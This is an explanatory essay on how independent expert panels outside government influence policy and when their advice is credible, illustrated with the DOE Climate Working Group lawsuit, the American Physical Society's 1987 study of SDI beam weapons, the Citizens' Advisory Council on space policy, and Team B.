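# Independent expert panels on AI safety outside government: how they influence policy and when their advice is credible

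## What an outside expert panel is and what its independence consists of

An outside expert panel is a group of specialists who advise a government or a company without being its officials or employees. In AI safety, panels usually advise on whether the most capable models could help somebody build a weapon, whether developers could lose control of them, and what the law should require of the companies that train them (the frontier developers). The staff of those companies know the systems best but also profit from them, and few ministers or legislators can check what the staff say. One response is to consult outside experts, as governments and their critics did on missile defence, epidemics and climate change long before AI.

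A panel's convener is the person or body that sets it up and chooses its members. The convener may be a private citizen, a learned society, a campaign group or the company that wants the advice. Some panels write one report and dissolve. Others grade companies year after year, or hold track two talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts of rival states on matters their governments negotiate. Embedded evaluators, the newest kind, are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with some of an employee's access. Many of these groups work alongside an official channel, meaning the agency, committee or institute that a government has assigned to give the same advice.

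### Four things that resemble a panel

An official advisory committee may include the same professors as a private panel, but a government sets up or runs the committee, which creates legal duties. A regulator is more clearly different from a panel because it can issue orders and punish those who ignore them, while a panel can only persuade.

A paid auditor is harder to distinguish from a panel. An auditor works for a client under contract and usually checks the client's conduct against a stated standard. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) say that a company's ethics board could check whether the company complies with regulations, standards or its own policies, and that the board could hand this job to an audit firm. They also suggest that a board might look for flaws in a more open-ended way. The best available way to tell a panel from an auditor is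 to check whether it is free to pursue questions the client did not ask.

People who sign an open letter endorse a finished text and aren't expected to have examined evidence together. Here too, some cases fall in between. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report that questioned the severity of global warming, and more than 85 scientists answered with a 459-page rebuttal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The rebuttal was a public protest with many signatories, but as a piece of work it is closer to a panel's report than to a letter.

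### Five questions about independence

A panel is independent to the extent that those it advises or judges do not control it. They can exert control through appointment, money, access, publication or dismissal, so anyone assessing a panel's independence can ask about each of these five.

1. Who appoints the members, and who can dismiss them? Chris Wright, the US Energy Secretary, picked all five members of the Climate Working Group, the authors of the July 2025 report. "I assembled this team", he wrote in a letter of thanks from the U.S. Department of Energy (2025).
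2. Who pays the experts, for this work and for the rest of their working lives? A tie of money, employment or loyalty that gives an expert a stake in the conclusion is a conflict of interest. Four of the forty members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI hold their main posts at large US technology firms, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out.
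3. What access do the experts have, that is, which documents, systems and people may they examine? Axon, a supplier of police equipment, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned, Schuett and colleagues recount.
4. Who has editorial control, the power to decide what appears in print and to remove passages? The Climate Working Group took on its report on condition that no government official would have editorial oversight, a condition that a federal judge, Young (2025), in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, quoted from the report itself.
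5. Does anyone have a duty to respond, meaning an obligation to say publicly whether they accept the advice, and why? When a presidential advisory committee submits a public report, the President or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what action will follow or why none will, under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024).

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Unpaid experts with full control of their text may have only press releases to examine, and experts with full access to a laboratory may need its permission to publish. On a panel that sits for years, who can dismiss members probably matters more than who first appointed them, because members feel the risk of dismissal every time they draft something unwelcome.

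### Credibility, legitimacy and usefulness

Independence matters mainly for the sake of credibility: how far a well-informed listener has reason to change their mind because the panel said something. This is a stricter measure than reputation. If a convener chooses people whose conclusion everybody can foresee, the conclusion brings little news. The arguments may still be good, but the listener has to weigh them as if a stranger had sent them. (Formal models of advice give the point an exact form.)

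Credibility alone is not enough for a panel to succeed. It also needs legitimacy, meaning that those affected accept that it has a right to speak and has gone about its work fairly. To be useful, its advice must reach decision-makers in time and in a form they can act on. Tony Oweke, who once represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the United Nations, described the conflict between legitimacy and scientific credibility for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026. In his account, governments grant legitimacy to bodies that respond to their priorities and represent varied national circumstances, while scientific credibility depends on rigour, distance from political influence and freedom to report what governments would rather not hear. He argued that too much government involvement damages the science, while complete isolation leaves findings that policymakers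 cannot use.

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments help frame the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists remain in charge of the evidence. Under this arrangement, each cycle takes six to seven years. An assessment of frontier AI on that timetable would describe models that hardly anyone still used. The UN's AI panel is to report annually instead, with shorter briefs in between that receive less scientific scrutiny.

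The Climate Working Group, by contrast, wrote a report that was extremely useful to officials who wanted to repeal a climate rule, but that critics among climate scientists called biased and full of errors. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the report 22 times in its proposal, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026). A court found the process unlawful. A private panel can just as easily do careful, independent work that no official reads.

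Access creates its own conflict, because a panel needs information that belongs to someone else. A company that admits outsiders can set confidentiality terms and decide whom to invite next time. Schuett and colleagues see advantages in closeness, since a whistleblower could bring sensitive material to a board that belongs to the company, or has a contract with it, with less worry about confidentiality than if the board were unconnected. They add that an ethics board usually cannot force the directors to do anything, so its influence will often depend on good relations with them. But members can lose those good relations by writing a harsh report. Formal power does not solve the problem of access either. Company directors can replace senior executives, but many work part-time and rely on what management tells them.

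Experts who stay outside a company can write what they like from public documents, but the company can reply that they have not seen the real evidence. Most arrangements fall somewhere between staying outside the company and working inside it. It seems to matter most whether a written agreement sets the experts' access in advance, and whether they may say publicly that the company refused them something.

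### How a private group reaches official policy

A private panel has no formal role in the decisions it hopes to affect, but it can draft papers for an incoming administration. Between an election and an inauguration, a new team has many posts to fill and few policies worked out in detail, so a finished paper on a neglected subject is unusually useful. The panel's members can also take office. They can then promote its advice from within government without first having to win a hearing, but they are no longer outsiders. Private groups concerned with missile defence and Soviet arms used both methods around the election of Ronald Reagan in 1980.

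The third route is to supply technical findings that an official process needs. Regulators have to justify their rules with evidence, and findings that arrive while they are drafting can go directly into the text. The fourth is public pressure, where experts address newspapers, legislators and voters to try to make their advice harder to ignore. The scientists who wrote the 459-page rebuttal did this. But *U.S. federal court says Energy Department climate group violated law* (Volcovici) reports that the EPA's proposal was under final review at the White House in January 2026.

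Influence is easy to overstate on any of these routes, because officials often seek out experts who already agree with them. In the climate case, emails that the government had to release show that an Energy Department appointee told the group in April 2025 that the EPA would "wait for this work and include it in its rulemaking", and mentioned the legal team that was already drafting the rule. The Environmental Defense Fund, which published these emails, was a plaintiff and chose what to quote, but the dates show that the policy aim came before the advice. The report helped the EPA by supporting a course it was already taking, not by changing that course.

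### The Federal Advisory Committee Act and the Climate Working Group

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 legally separates official committees from private panels. It covers any committee, panel, task force or similar group that the President or an agency establishes or "utilizes" to obtain advice or recommendations. Before the group may meet, it must have a charter stating its purpose, cost and expected duration. Its membership must be fairly balanced in points of view, with safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests or the appointing authority. The public may attend meetings, file statements and inspect the minutes, drafts and working papers, subject to the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. An agency head who wants to close a session must give reasons in writing. A federal officer must attend every meeting and may adjourn it. The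 Act protects openness and balance better than independence, because the government keeps control of appointments and much of the agenda.

The Act exempts committees of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve from these duties. It also exempts committees of the Director of National Intelligence if the Director finds that national security prevents compliance. Committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates fall outside the Act's definition and must meet separate requirements.

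Whether the Act covers a private panel depends on whether the government "utilizes" it. The eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the implementing rules that the government reissued in December 2025, defines this as actual management or control of the group's operation by the President, a federal officer or an agency. The rules exclude committees that non-federal bodies create and the executive branch does not actually manage or control. They also exclude meetings at which an existing private group presents views it has already formed. A private convener can therefore choose like-minded members, meet in private, withhold drafts and give officials a finished report without breaching the Act. Outsiders cannot count on seeing how such a panel reached its advice. The gap exists because requiring every association to open its meetings before it could write to a minister would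 heavily burden free association.

The Climate Working Group, convened by the US Department of Energy, was a borderline case between an outside panel and a government one. Its five members, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all question prevailing climate science or policy. They met in secret at least 18 times, according to records described by the Los Angeles Times. The department published their report on the day the EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding, its 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten health and the environment. Much US climate policy rests on that finding. Two weeks later, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued. The department soon disbanded the group and argued that the case was moot.

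Its other defence was an exception for groups that merely "exchange facts or information" with an official. Young rejected this on 17 September 2025, comparing the climate group with those in two older cases. The Act did not apply when the White House brought in an entirely new set of people every two weeks to exchange views. It did apply when an agency assembled a team solely to draft an ecological assessment, even though the agency had told the team to make no recommendations. The climate group resembled that team. Its members had written one report at the Secretary's invitation, and their conclusion urged an approach to policy that weighed the benefits of carbon dioxide as well as its risks. The judge wrote that calling this a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry".

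The judge refused an injunction, however, because the plaintiffs could challenge any final rule later. The EPA's comment period was due to close on 22 September, and the plaintiffs still did not have the group's records. In December the Justice Department stopped contesting the claim, and the judge ordered the Department of Energy to release the records (Clark, 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). A further order in January covered the names of government employees who had reviewed the draft. The final judgment of 30 January 2026 declared that the group was subject to the Act, held that disclosure had remedied the plaintiffs' injury and dismissed the EPA from the case (Climate Litigation Database, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*). Although it had broken the law, the Department of Energy could still use the report and keep it online.

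Excerpts from the papers, published by the Environmental Defense Fund, show an Energy Department appointee giving the members their "exact charge", which was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding, and passing on deadlines from the EPA. This is consistent with the promise of no editorial oversight, since the members could control every sentence of their report while officials controlled the membership, the question and the schedule. A reader who asked only about editorial control would have judged the group independent.

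In an interview for E&E News' *Disbanded DOE climate group vows to continue work*, Curry blamed paperwork errors and said she was frustrated that the department had not set the group up properly. A charter and open meetings would have ended the secrecy, but balance would have been harder to achieve with those five members. After the group was dissolved, they registered their own website. Pielke's *DOE Climate Working Group RIP* quotes Curry's plan for the five to revise the report and prepare others "as an independent team". The team may meet in private as long as no official manages it.

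## Two private panels on missile defence: the Citizens' Advisory Council and the American Physical Society study

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan ended a speech on defence policy by asking American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", formally began in January 1984. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in a 1972 treaty to stay largely undefended against missiles, so that fear of retaliation would deter each from attacking. Reagan hoped to rely on missile defences instead.

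Early interest was mostly in directed-energy weapons, which would disable a missile with a laser or particle beam. The main alternative was the kinetic weapon, an interceptor that destroys a missile by crashing into it. Supporters of both wanted to hit missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes when the engines are still burning and the missile has not released its warheads and decoys.

The Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy promoted missile defence before and after the speech. Its members knew people in the White House, and several later claimed credit for the speech. A study group of the American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body of American physicists, tried to establish how far the beam weapons were from working. The group saw secret research, but in return it had to show its text to the officials whose programme it was assessing.

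### The Citizens' Advisory Council

The council grew out of two private societies, the American Astronautical Society and the L-5 Society, which campaigned for human settlements in space. According to Michaud (1986), in *Organizing for Politics*, a chapter of his history of the American space movement, their leaders planned a meeting after Reagan's victory in November 1980 to influence the new administration's space policy. Jerry Pournelle, a science fiction writer with good contacts among conservatives, sent out the invitations. He became chairman when neither of the expected chairmen could attend, and still was when Michaud wrote. According to later accounts from the council's own circle, the group also prepared many of the space papers for Reagan's transition team in 1980. Michaud does not mention these papers, and the claim seems to rest on the members' word.

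About thirty people met at the home of the novelist Larry Niven from 30 January to 1 February 1981, ten days after Reagan's inauguration. They included the novelists Robert Heinlein and Poul Anderson, several former astronauts, a former head of NASA, the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, and Lowell Wood, a weapons physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Retired officers, including Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, joined later meetings. Grants from the L-5 Society and the Vaughan Foundation and gifts from members paid for the work. No official chose or paid the experts, so the council was formally independent of the government it advised.

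The Citizens' Advisory Council was less independent of the aerospace industry. *Space, The Crucial Frontier* (Gluckman, 1981), a report on the first meeting for the L-5 Society's newsletter, identifies one participant, Gordon Woodcock, as the manager of Boeing's study of a space operations centre. The meeting's plan called for such a centre in low Earth orbit, at $5 million in the next fiscal year and $4 billion in all. It also asked for $30 million a year to study solar power satellites, which the L-5 Society was already campaigning for. Both ideas may have been good, but the experts were recommending their own projects, and few people in the room had any reason to argue against them.

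Missile defence was a smaller theme in 1981. In its first report, the council mainly asked Reagan to announce a bold plan for an industrial base in orbit, large space structures and a base on the Moon before the end of the century. On weapons, it wrote cautiously, "Space based beam weapons may develop into reliable missile defenses." In a much bolder passage, quoted by Michaud (1986) in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, the council expected a strategic war late in the century to end in the "total and quite bloodless triumph" of whichever nation owned a space laser system. Gluckman left weapons out of his summary of the recommendations.

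The council's report on missile defence, *Space and Assured Survival*, came out of a meeting in August 1983, five months after Reagan's speech. It called for deploying defensive systems immediately and described the President's proposal as "morally correct, technologically feasible, and economically desirable". Pournelle presented the recommendations as a compromise between camps that favoured different technologies. Maxwell Hunter, a Lockheed engineer, had long argued for chemical lasers in orbit. Graham wanted interceptors built from existing technology, and Wood was working on X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions.

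The members disagreed about which weapon to build, but all of them already believed that some weapon would work, so an official who had seen the guest list could have predicted their verdict on feasibility.

### Whether the council led to Reagan's speech

In 1985 Heinlein wrote to Barney Oliver, a former laboratory director at Hewlett-Packard who doubted that SDI would work. He said that "endless effort by a mere handful of us" had brought the matter to Reagan's attention and resulted in the speech. The historian McCray quotes the letter, from Heinlein's papers, in *The Right(wing) Stuff*. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist who attended the meetings, gave a similar account in 1994. He recalled the members arguing that defence was more stable and more principled than a hair-trigger offence. He remembered their August 1984 meeting as a celebration of pioneering work that had succeeded.

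Pournelle's account includes more details that an outsider can check. He said that somebody hand-carried the first report to the office of William Clark, a Reagan adviser, "within hours". The L-5 Society claimed that Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, had read it and that a copy had reached the President's desk. Pournelle had a letter from Robert McFarlane, a later deputy national security adviser, acknowledging receipt of the council's work, and letters of praise from Reagan and from George Keyworth, the President's science adviser. Keyworth once asked Wood to represent him at a meeting he could not attend. Pournelle had also contributed to Reagan's speeches when Reagan was governor of California, so the contacts are plausible.

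These letters show that the council's work reached senior staff and that they answered it politely, but not that anybody changed a plan because of it. Victor Reis, Keyworth's assistant director for space, believed that the reports never reached the President and had little effect on policy. His denial isn't conclusive either, because he could not have known everything that others brought to the President, and McCray notes that former White House officials would understandably resist the idea that science fiction writers had influenced them.

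Peter Westwick, a historian of the aerospace industry, found "no contemporary evidence" that the council played a direct part in the change of policy. The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light* lists the causes he considers more important. Engineers had made progress with microelectronics, radar, infrared sensors and beam weapons. Strategists disagreed about where to base the new MX missile and worried about the vulnerability of submarines. The campaign for a nuclear freeze and a letter from the Catholic bishops had added moral pressure to find an alternative to mutual destruction.

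The idea of lasers in orbit was also widely discussed before the council existed. Pournelle and the strategist Stefan Possony had raised the possibility in a 1969 book, but Hunter did more to spread it in Washington. He began circulating a paper on space lasers in early 1978, and *Newsweek* mentioned it that February. Senator Malcolm Wallop drew on Hunter's work for an article in 1979, and late that year Hunter and three other industry engineers briefed a number of senators.

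High Frontier, another private group, had more direct access to the President. Its founder, Graham, had directed the Defense Intelligence Agency, advised Reagan's 1980 campaign and served on Team B, the outside panel that reassessed Soviet forces in 1976. Corporations and wealthy individuals funded the work, first through the American Security Council Foundation and then through the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Koglin's history thesis *High Frontier* (2021), based partly on the members' papers, lists ten panellists. They included the physicist Edward Teller, known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, and three members of Reagan's "Kitchen Cabinet" of informal advisers. Keyworth attended as a White House observer.

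Koglin writes that High Frontier began on orders from the White House, while Michaud describes a private initiative. If Koglin is right, officials were commissioning advice from people who already agreed with them. The panel presented its findings to Reagan on 8 January 1982, but by then it had split between Teller, who wanted advanced beam weapons, and Graham, who wanted interceptors that the country could build immediately. The administration did not adopt the plan, and Koglin reports that historians disagree about whether High Frontier contributed meaningfully to SDI. The Citizens' Advisory Council has a weaker claim to have influenced SDI, because it sent Reagan reports, whereas High Frontier met him in person.

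Similar wording does not settle whether the council influenced Reagan's March 1983 speech. Peter Vajk, a council member, wrote in 1978 that space lasers would make intercontinental missiles "totally obsolete", and Benford used the word in a magazine article in 1981. But Senator Harrison Schmitt also spoke in May 1981 of technology that would make weapons of mass destruction obsolete, so Reagan's speechwriters could have picked up the phrase elsewhere. Pournelle also claimed that language from the council appeared in Reagan's State of the Union address of January 1984. Michaud compared the texts and found some similarities, but that address came ten months after the March 1983 speech.

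A claim of indirect influence is easier to defend. Westwick credits the L-5 Society and other space enthusiasts with building early support for space-based defence by arguing for it in public, and Graham hired some of his staff from the society, which had mailing lists and political experience. Slaughter (2024) argues in *The Wrath of Khong* that an earlier generation's science fiction helped American policymakers define their situation in space and judge whether a policy was morally right, but finds that it did not help them predict whether a policy would succeed. The council seems to have helped policymakers in much the same ways and to have had the same weakness in predicting success.

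Showing direct influence would require different evidence, such as a draft of the speech or a staff memorandum from before March 1983 that drew on the council's report. McCray knew of no such document. Conversations may have gone unrecorded, so the historians cannot rule out that a council member said something that influenced Reagan. But several better-placed people were promoting the same idea, and Reagan had acted in a 1940 film about a ray that disabled enemy aircraft.

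### How the physicists gained access to secret work

Reagan's speech divided the physicists whose help he had asked for. In November 1983 the APS Council, the society's governing body, authorised a study of directed-energy weapons, hoping that its experts could see classified research. Lubkin (1987) recounts the project's history in *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. Richard DeLauer, then the Pentagon's under secretary for research, endorsed an independent and impartial study in a letter that December. He evidently expected the physicists to end up supporting Reagan's plan, since he added that the study "could be highly beneficial in coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims".

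The co-chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on laser spectroscopy, and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Five of the group's fifteen members worked at the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories, the US Military Academy or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so the group was not wholly outside government. Their careers depended on military research, which might have made them more favourable to SDI, and their presence made it harder for SDI's supporters to dismiss the group as hostile academics. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation each gave $200,000, and the APS paid the rest. Keyworth had offered to try to arrange federal money, but the study received none.

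The society also appointed a six-member review committee, under George Pake of Xerox, to advise its Council on the study. The committee included two Nobel laureates in laser physics, Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow, and Michael May of Livermore. When the study group handed in a draft in June 1986, the reviewers told it to produce something closer to a finished report before sending it to the government. A security review followed, which, unlike this scientific review, was a condition of access.

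Government agencies, national laboratories and contractors gave the group classified information and extensive help. On 25 September 1986 the group submitted a report of more than 800 typed pages, which it believed was unclassified, to Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, director of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO). In December the SDIO replied that it considered roughly half the text classified. The two sides went through the report paragraph by paragraph just before Christmas. Members then rewrote the passages the SDIO objected to, often replacing secret figures with their own calculations or with references to published work.

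An SDIO official, Louis Marquet, announced at the end of January that the report was about to appear. Lawyers and classification officers at the SDIO, the State Department, the Department of Energy, the three armed services and the office of the Secretary of Defense then read it. On 21 March Patel received a version with so much cut that he and his colleagues refused to accept it. After negotiations the officials restored some of the cut material, and the APS released the report on 23 April 1987. Marquet's public promise probably helped the physicists, because refusing to release the report would by then have been embarrassing. One member told Lubkin that some SDIO staff had also helped by pushing the bureaucracy hard to get the report out.

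Pake told the APS Council that the review had led to "some small but significant deletions". He thought the only serious loss was detail about some of the countermeasures an attacker could use, and he stressed that the deleted detail was a very small fraction of the material on that topic. Still, the deletions favoured the programme, because readers of the public version learned of slightly fewer ways to defeat the shield than the panel knew.

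In exchange, Pake could write on the society's behalf that the authors had seen classified information and that nothing hidden from the public would invalidate their basic conclusions. No group working from newspapers and journals could have made that statement. Evaluators at AI companies have since accepted comparable terms, with the company in the Pentagon's role.

### What the study group found

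The American Physical Society's *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* left open whether missile defence was possible. Its executive summary said there was too little information to decide whether the necessary improvements could be achieved. The group estimated that, even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to know enough for an informed decision. They did not expect a missile defence to have a substantial directed-energy component before 2000, and none was in place by then.

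Every candidate weapon needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality. Editors introducing excerpts from the report in The Scientist's *APS* put the shortfalls at factors of 100 to 1 million or more. Engineers would have to make these improvements together because the parts of a weapon depend on each other. For example, a stronger beam is useless if it destroys the mirror that aims it.

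The group's four-step calculation for the excimer laser shows how it reached such figures. This laser produces pulses of ultraviolet light from short-lived molecules in an electrically excited gas. As a weapon, it would stand on the ground and fire at orbiting mirrors, which would redirect the beam to a rising missile.

1. The best laser of this type had produced about 10 kilojoules in a single pulse lasting a millionth of a second.
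2. The group assumed that only a quarter of the energy would survive the journey, because of losses at the mirrors and in the atmosphere. To deliver a destructive pulse, the laser would have to emit at least 100 megajoules, of which about 25 would arrive.
3. Dividing the requirement by the achievement gives 100,000,000 joules ÷ 10,000 joules = 10,000. The laser fell short by four orders of magnitude, that is, four powers of ten.
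4. To deal with many missiles it would ideally fire ten times a second. Ten pulses of 100 megajoules each second amount to an average output of 1 gigawatt.

The last figure understates the difficulty, because these lasers turned only 2 to 7 per cent of the energy supplied to them into light. An output of 1 gigawatt would require a supply of roughly 14 to 50 gigawatts during a battle, about the output of 14 to 50 large nuclear reactors. The group thought that engineers might reach that output by merging the beams of modules of a few hundred kilowatts each, which would take thousands of modules. One merging technique needed to improve at least a hundredfold, and another required keeping the light waves from many modules in step, which nobody had yet demonstrated.

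Cloud multiplied the cost again, because the country would need five to seven complete installations to rely on having one available. The group estimated that five lasers in different climates would give a 99.7 per cent chance that at least one had a clear sky, and that seven would give 99.97 per cent. These figures fit a simple model in which cloud blocks each site about 31 per cent of the time, independently of the others, so that cloud blocks all five about 0.3 per cent of the time (0.31⁵).

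At the press conference, Patel was careful to tell reporters that "We did not say whether it will work", because the group did not know "what 'it' is and what 'works' means". But at least one newspaper later reported that the panel had found space-based lasers unfeasible, a stronger conclusion than the group had drawn.

### The critics and the authors' replies

The Heritage Foundation, which had sponsored High Frontier, attacked the study the day after its release. In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, Holmes (1987) accepted that the panel had described the scientific problems respectably. He objected that it had ignored kinetic weapons, had not substantiated its timetable, and had judged the survival of a space-based defence without seriously analysing Soviet tactics and countermeasures. The last complaint was partly unfair, since the security review had removed some of the detail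 on countermeasures. The complaint about the timetable was odd, because Holmes himself wrote in the article that scientists working on SDI had long said some of these weapons would need at least ten years.

On 19 May Frederick Seitz and Lowell Wood presented the case against the APS report to Republican members of Congress. Seitz was a former president of the APS and chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee. He wrote in *APS Report Has Numerous Errors* that the report was "not worthy of serious consideration" in the national debate. Wood, who had been at the Citizens' Advisory Council's first meeting, questioned the panel's motives and said that some of the study's members and reviewers either opposed SDI or had private reservations about it. Two days later, in *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI*, Holmes (1987) called on the society to withdraw the report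 and start again.

Wood based his technical points on a long paper by Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Canavan rejected the political part of the attack, telling Physics Today (1987) that "there was no cabal" and blaming the panel's "math" instead. This makes him the critic most worth taking seriously, and he was plainly right on one point.

The executive summary understated the demonstrated power of chemical lasers. It gave the figure as more than 200 kilowatts, but a later chapter of the same report acknowledged that such a laser had already exceeded 1 megawatt. A weapon needed about 20 megawatts, so the laser fell short by a factor of 20, not the 100 implied by the summary. According to *Physics Today*, the group had used the correct number in an early draft, and the SDI office had changed it during the classification review. After *Aviation Week* published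 the real figure, officials relented, and the physicists corrected the chapter but forgot the summary.

*Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) gives the two sides' differing accounts of these events. Canavan cited the SDIO's position that it had commented only on classification and that the society was responsible for content and editing. Bloembergen and Patel blamed classification requirements that had changed during the seven months of review. They admitted the clerical error, corrected it in the journal version and denied that it was deliberate. The panel should have caught the mistake, but the final changes came less than two weeks before release. SDI's own reviewers seem to have introduced the number that critics were treating as a sign of bias against SDI.

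Most of the other disputes were about assumptions. The report stated that a ground-based free-electron laser, which draws its light from a beam of fast electrons, would need an average output of 1 gigawatt. Canavan thought that about 4 megawatts per laser would be enough, because many lasers could share the work. The co-chairmen replied that a single laser would have to match the combined output of the 50 smaller ones he had in mind, which is 200 megawatts. They multiplied this by at least five to reach 1 gigawatt, because the beam would spread on its much longer path via relay mirrors. Canavan answered that the SDIO saw no basis for assuming a single laser, while the co-chairmen said that the SDIO's own designers had rejected the option of many small ones.

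A similar difference explains how Wood and Canavan could put existing chemical lasers within a factor of three of what was needed. They assumed short firing ranges and the missiles the Soviet Union already had. The APS group considered missiles the Soviet Union might build in response, and satellites high enough to survive an attack. The co-chairmen also pointed out that the record-setting laser could not be scaled up much further, so engineers would have to start again with another design. A reader who accepted Canavan's corrections could reasonably think the weapons were closer than the summary implied, but to think them nearly ready, the reader also had to accept that the Soviet Union would do little to adapt.

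Some of the attacks deserved less attention. In early May Congressman Henry Hyde sent his colleagues a magazine column claiming that the group had overestimated, by a factor of 30, the power needed to keep the satellites running. Physics Today put the real difference between the two estimates at about a factor of two. Park (1987), in *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, remarked that it was no great surprise that groups promoting SDI were trying to discredit the study.

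The programme's reply was milder than its supporters'. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) called the body of the report valuable and said officials would use it as a benchmark for progress. Officials were encouraged that the report had identified basically no new issues. They rejected the estimate of a decade or more, saying the group had not examined the question in any detail. The SDIO did not have to respond to a private society, but it did so point by point within a month, whereas the council's reports had received letters of thanks.

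The American Physical Society (APS) made its own position harder to defend when its Council issued a separate statement as the report came out, saying that SDI "should not be a controlling factor" in security planning or arms control. The study group had deliberately left arms control and strategy aside, and the SDIO noted that at least several of the group's members had not been consulted. Seitz cited the statement as proof that the Council was making a political declaration. A physicist who wrote to Physics Today (1987) that October shared some of this concern, but praised the report for keeping to physical and technical facts. The Council's policy conclusion may have been sensible, but the society had commissioned no work on it, and it gave critics a reason to doubt the panel's technical findings as well. Gwynne, in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, thought a political reading of such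 a report was almost inevitable, and the Council's statement encouraged one.

### The programme's shift to kinetic weapons

Holmes was right that the study contained little about the weapons the administration now meant to deploy first. The APS had chosen to study directed energy in 1983, when lasers dominated the discussion. While the group worked, the SDIO changed its emphasis, and by April 1987 it was presenting kinetic weapons as the short-term option. Pake acknowledged this in his letter to the APS Council. He wrote that under the new plans beam weapons would largely be used to tell real warheads from decoys, a task the group had covered but not as its main subject.

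The administration's plan in 1987 assumed 7,000 to 10,000 orbiting interceptors, with deployment to begin in the early to mid-1990s while research on lasers continued. This was close to Graham's 1982 proposal, when High Frontier recommended 432 satellites carrying dozens of interceptors each. The change began before the physicists published, so they can't be credited with it. Any effect on the budget is also hard to trace. Physics Today reported in June that both houses of Congress were determined to cut SDI's request for the next year by at least $2 billion, but Congress had been sceptical of the programme for some time.

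The APS panel could have avoided some of this by working faster or by asking to widen its remit. Working faster would have been difficult because security review alone took seven months, and a wider remit would have meant new briefings, new members and probably another round of classification. The most detailed independent assessment of SDI covered the weapons that the administration had postponed, and doubts about the interceptors came from elsewhere. Later in 1987, a newspaper described a report from Livermore, Wood's own laboratory, as potentially devastating to the programme because it questioned how well the kinetic weapons would work.

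## Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger, 1976

Edward Teller and Daniel Graham, who later sat on High Frontier's panel, both took part in a 1976 challenge to the CIA's view of Soviet nuclear forces. Teller belonged to the White House board that proposed the challenge, and Graham belonged to Team B, the panel of critics that the CIA brought in. Team B was an official commission approved by the director of the CIA, and its members read the agency's secret files. The Committee on the Present Danger, a private group formed the same year, had no such access, but it shared members with Team B and made a similar case to the public.

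### The estimates and their critics

A National Intelligence Estimate is a judgement that the American intelligence agencies prepare together for the President and other senior officials. The estimate on Soviet nuclear forces, NIE 11-3/8, came out each year in time for the new defence budget. Analysts from the CIA, the State Department, the Pentagon and the armed services worked on it, and the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, issued it as his own. The drafters described the Soviet Union's existing weapons, projected its future forces and judged what the forces were for. They had instructions not to compare Soviet strength with American. An agency that disagreed could add a dissent, which for many years appeared as a footnote.

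Critics objected mostly to the judgements about Soviet aims. Much American policy, including the 1972 treaty on missile defences, relied on mutual assured destruction, the idea that fear of retaliation would deter both sides from attacking. Critics said the drafters had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders believed this too, an error they called mirror-imaging, and so kept expecting them to stop building once they could retaliate. Senator Malcolm Wallop listed the results in his separate statement to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). By his account, the drafters first judged that the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, then that it was unlikely to go far beyond that number, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority.

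In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a leading nuclear weapons specialist, published evidence that US intelligence agencies had persistently underestimated the Soviet threat. Around the same time, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent. Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian who led Team B, recalls in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986) that the new figure cast further doubt on the agencies' estimates. The increase did not reflect any newly discovered tanks or missiles. Anne Cahn explains in *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993), written with the historian John Prados, that the CIA had come to think Soviet arms production was less efficient, so the same forces cost the country more.

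### How the exercise worked

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board consisted of business executives, retired officers and public figures who met several times a year to review the intelligence agencies' work. In August 1975 its chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Gerald Ford, in which outside experts would study the CIA's data to see whether they reached a different conclusion. William Colby, the CIA's director, doubted that a temporary group could do the job more thoroughly than the agencies, and asked the board to look first at an estimate already under way. Teller and John Foster, the board members pressing hardest for the proposal, already disagreed with some of the agencies' judgements. George Carver, a senior CIA official, noted that the proposal could look like a request for a body whose conclusions would be "more compatible with their thinking".

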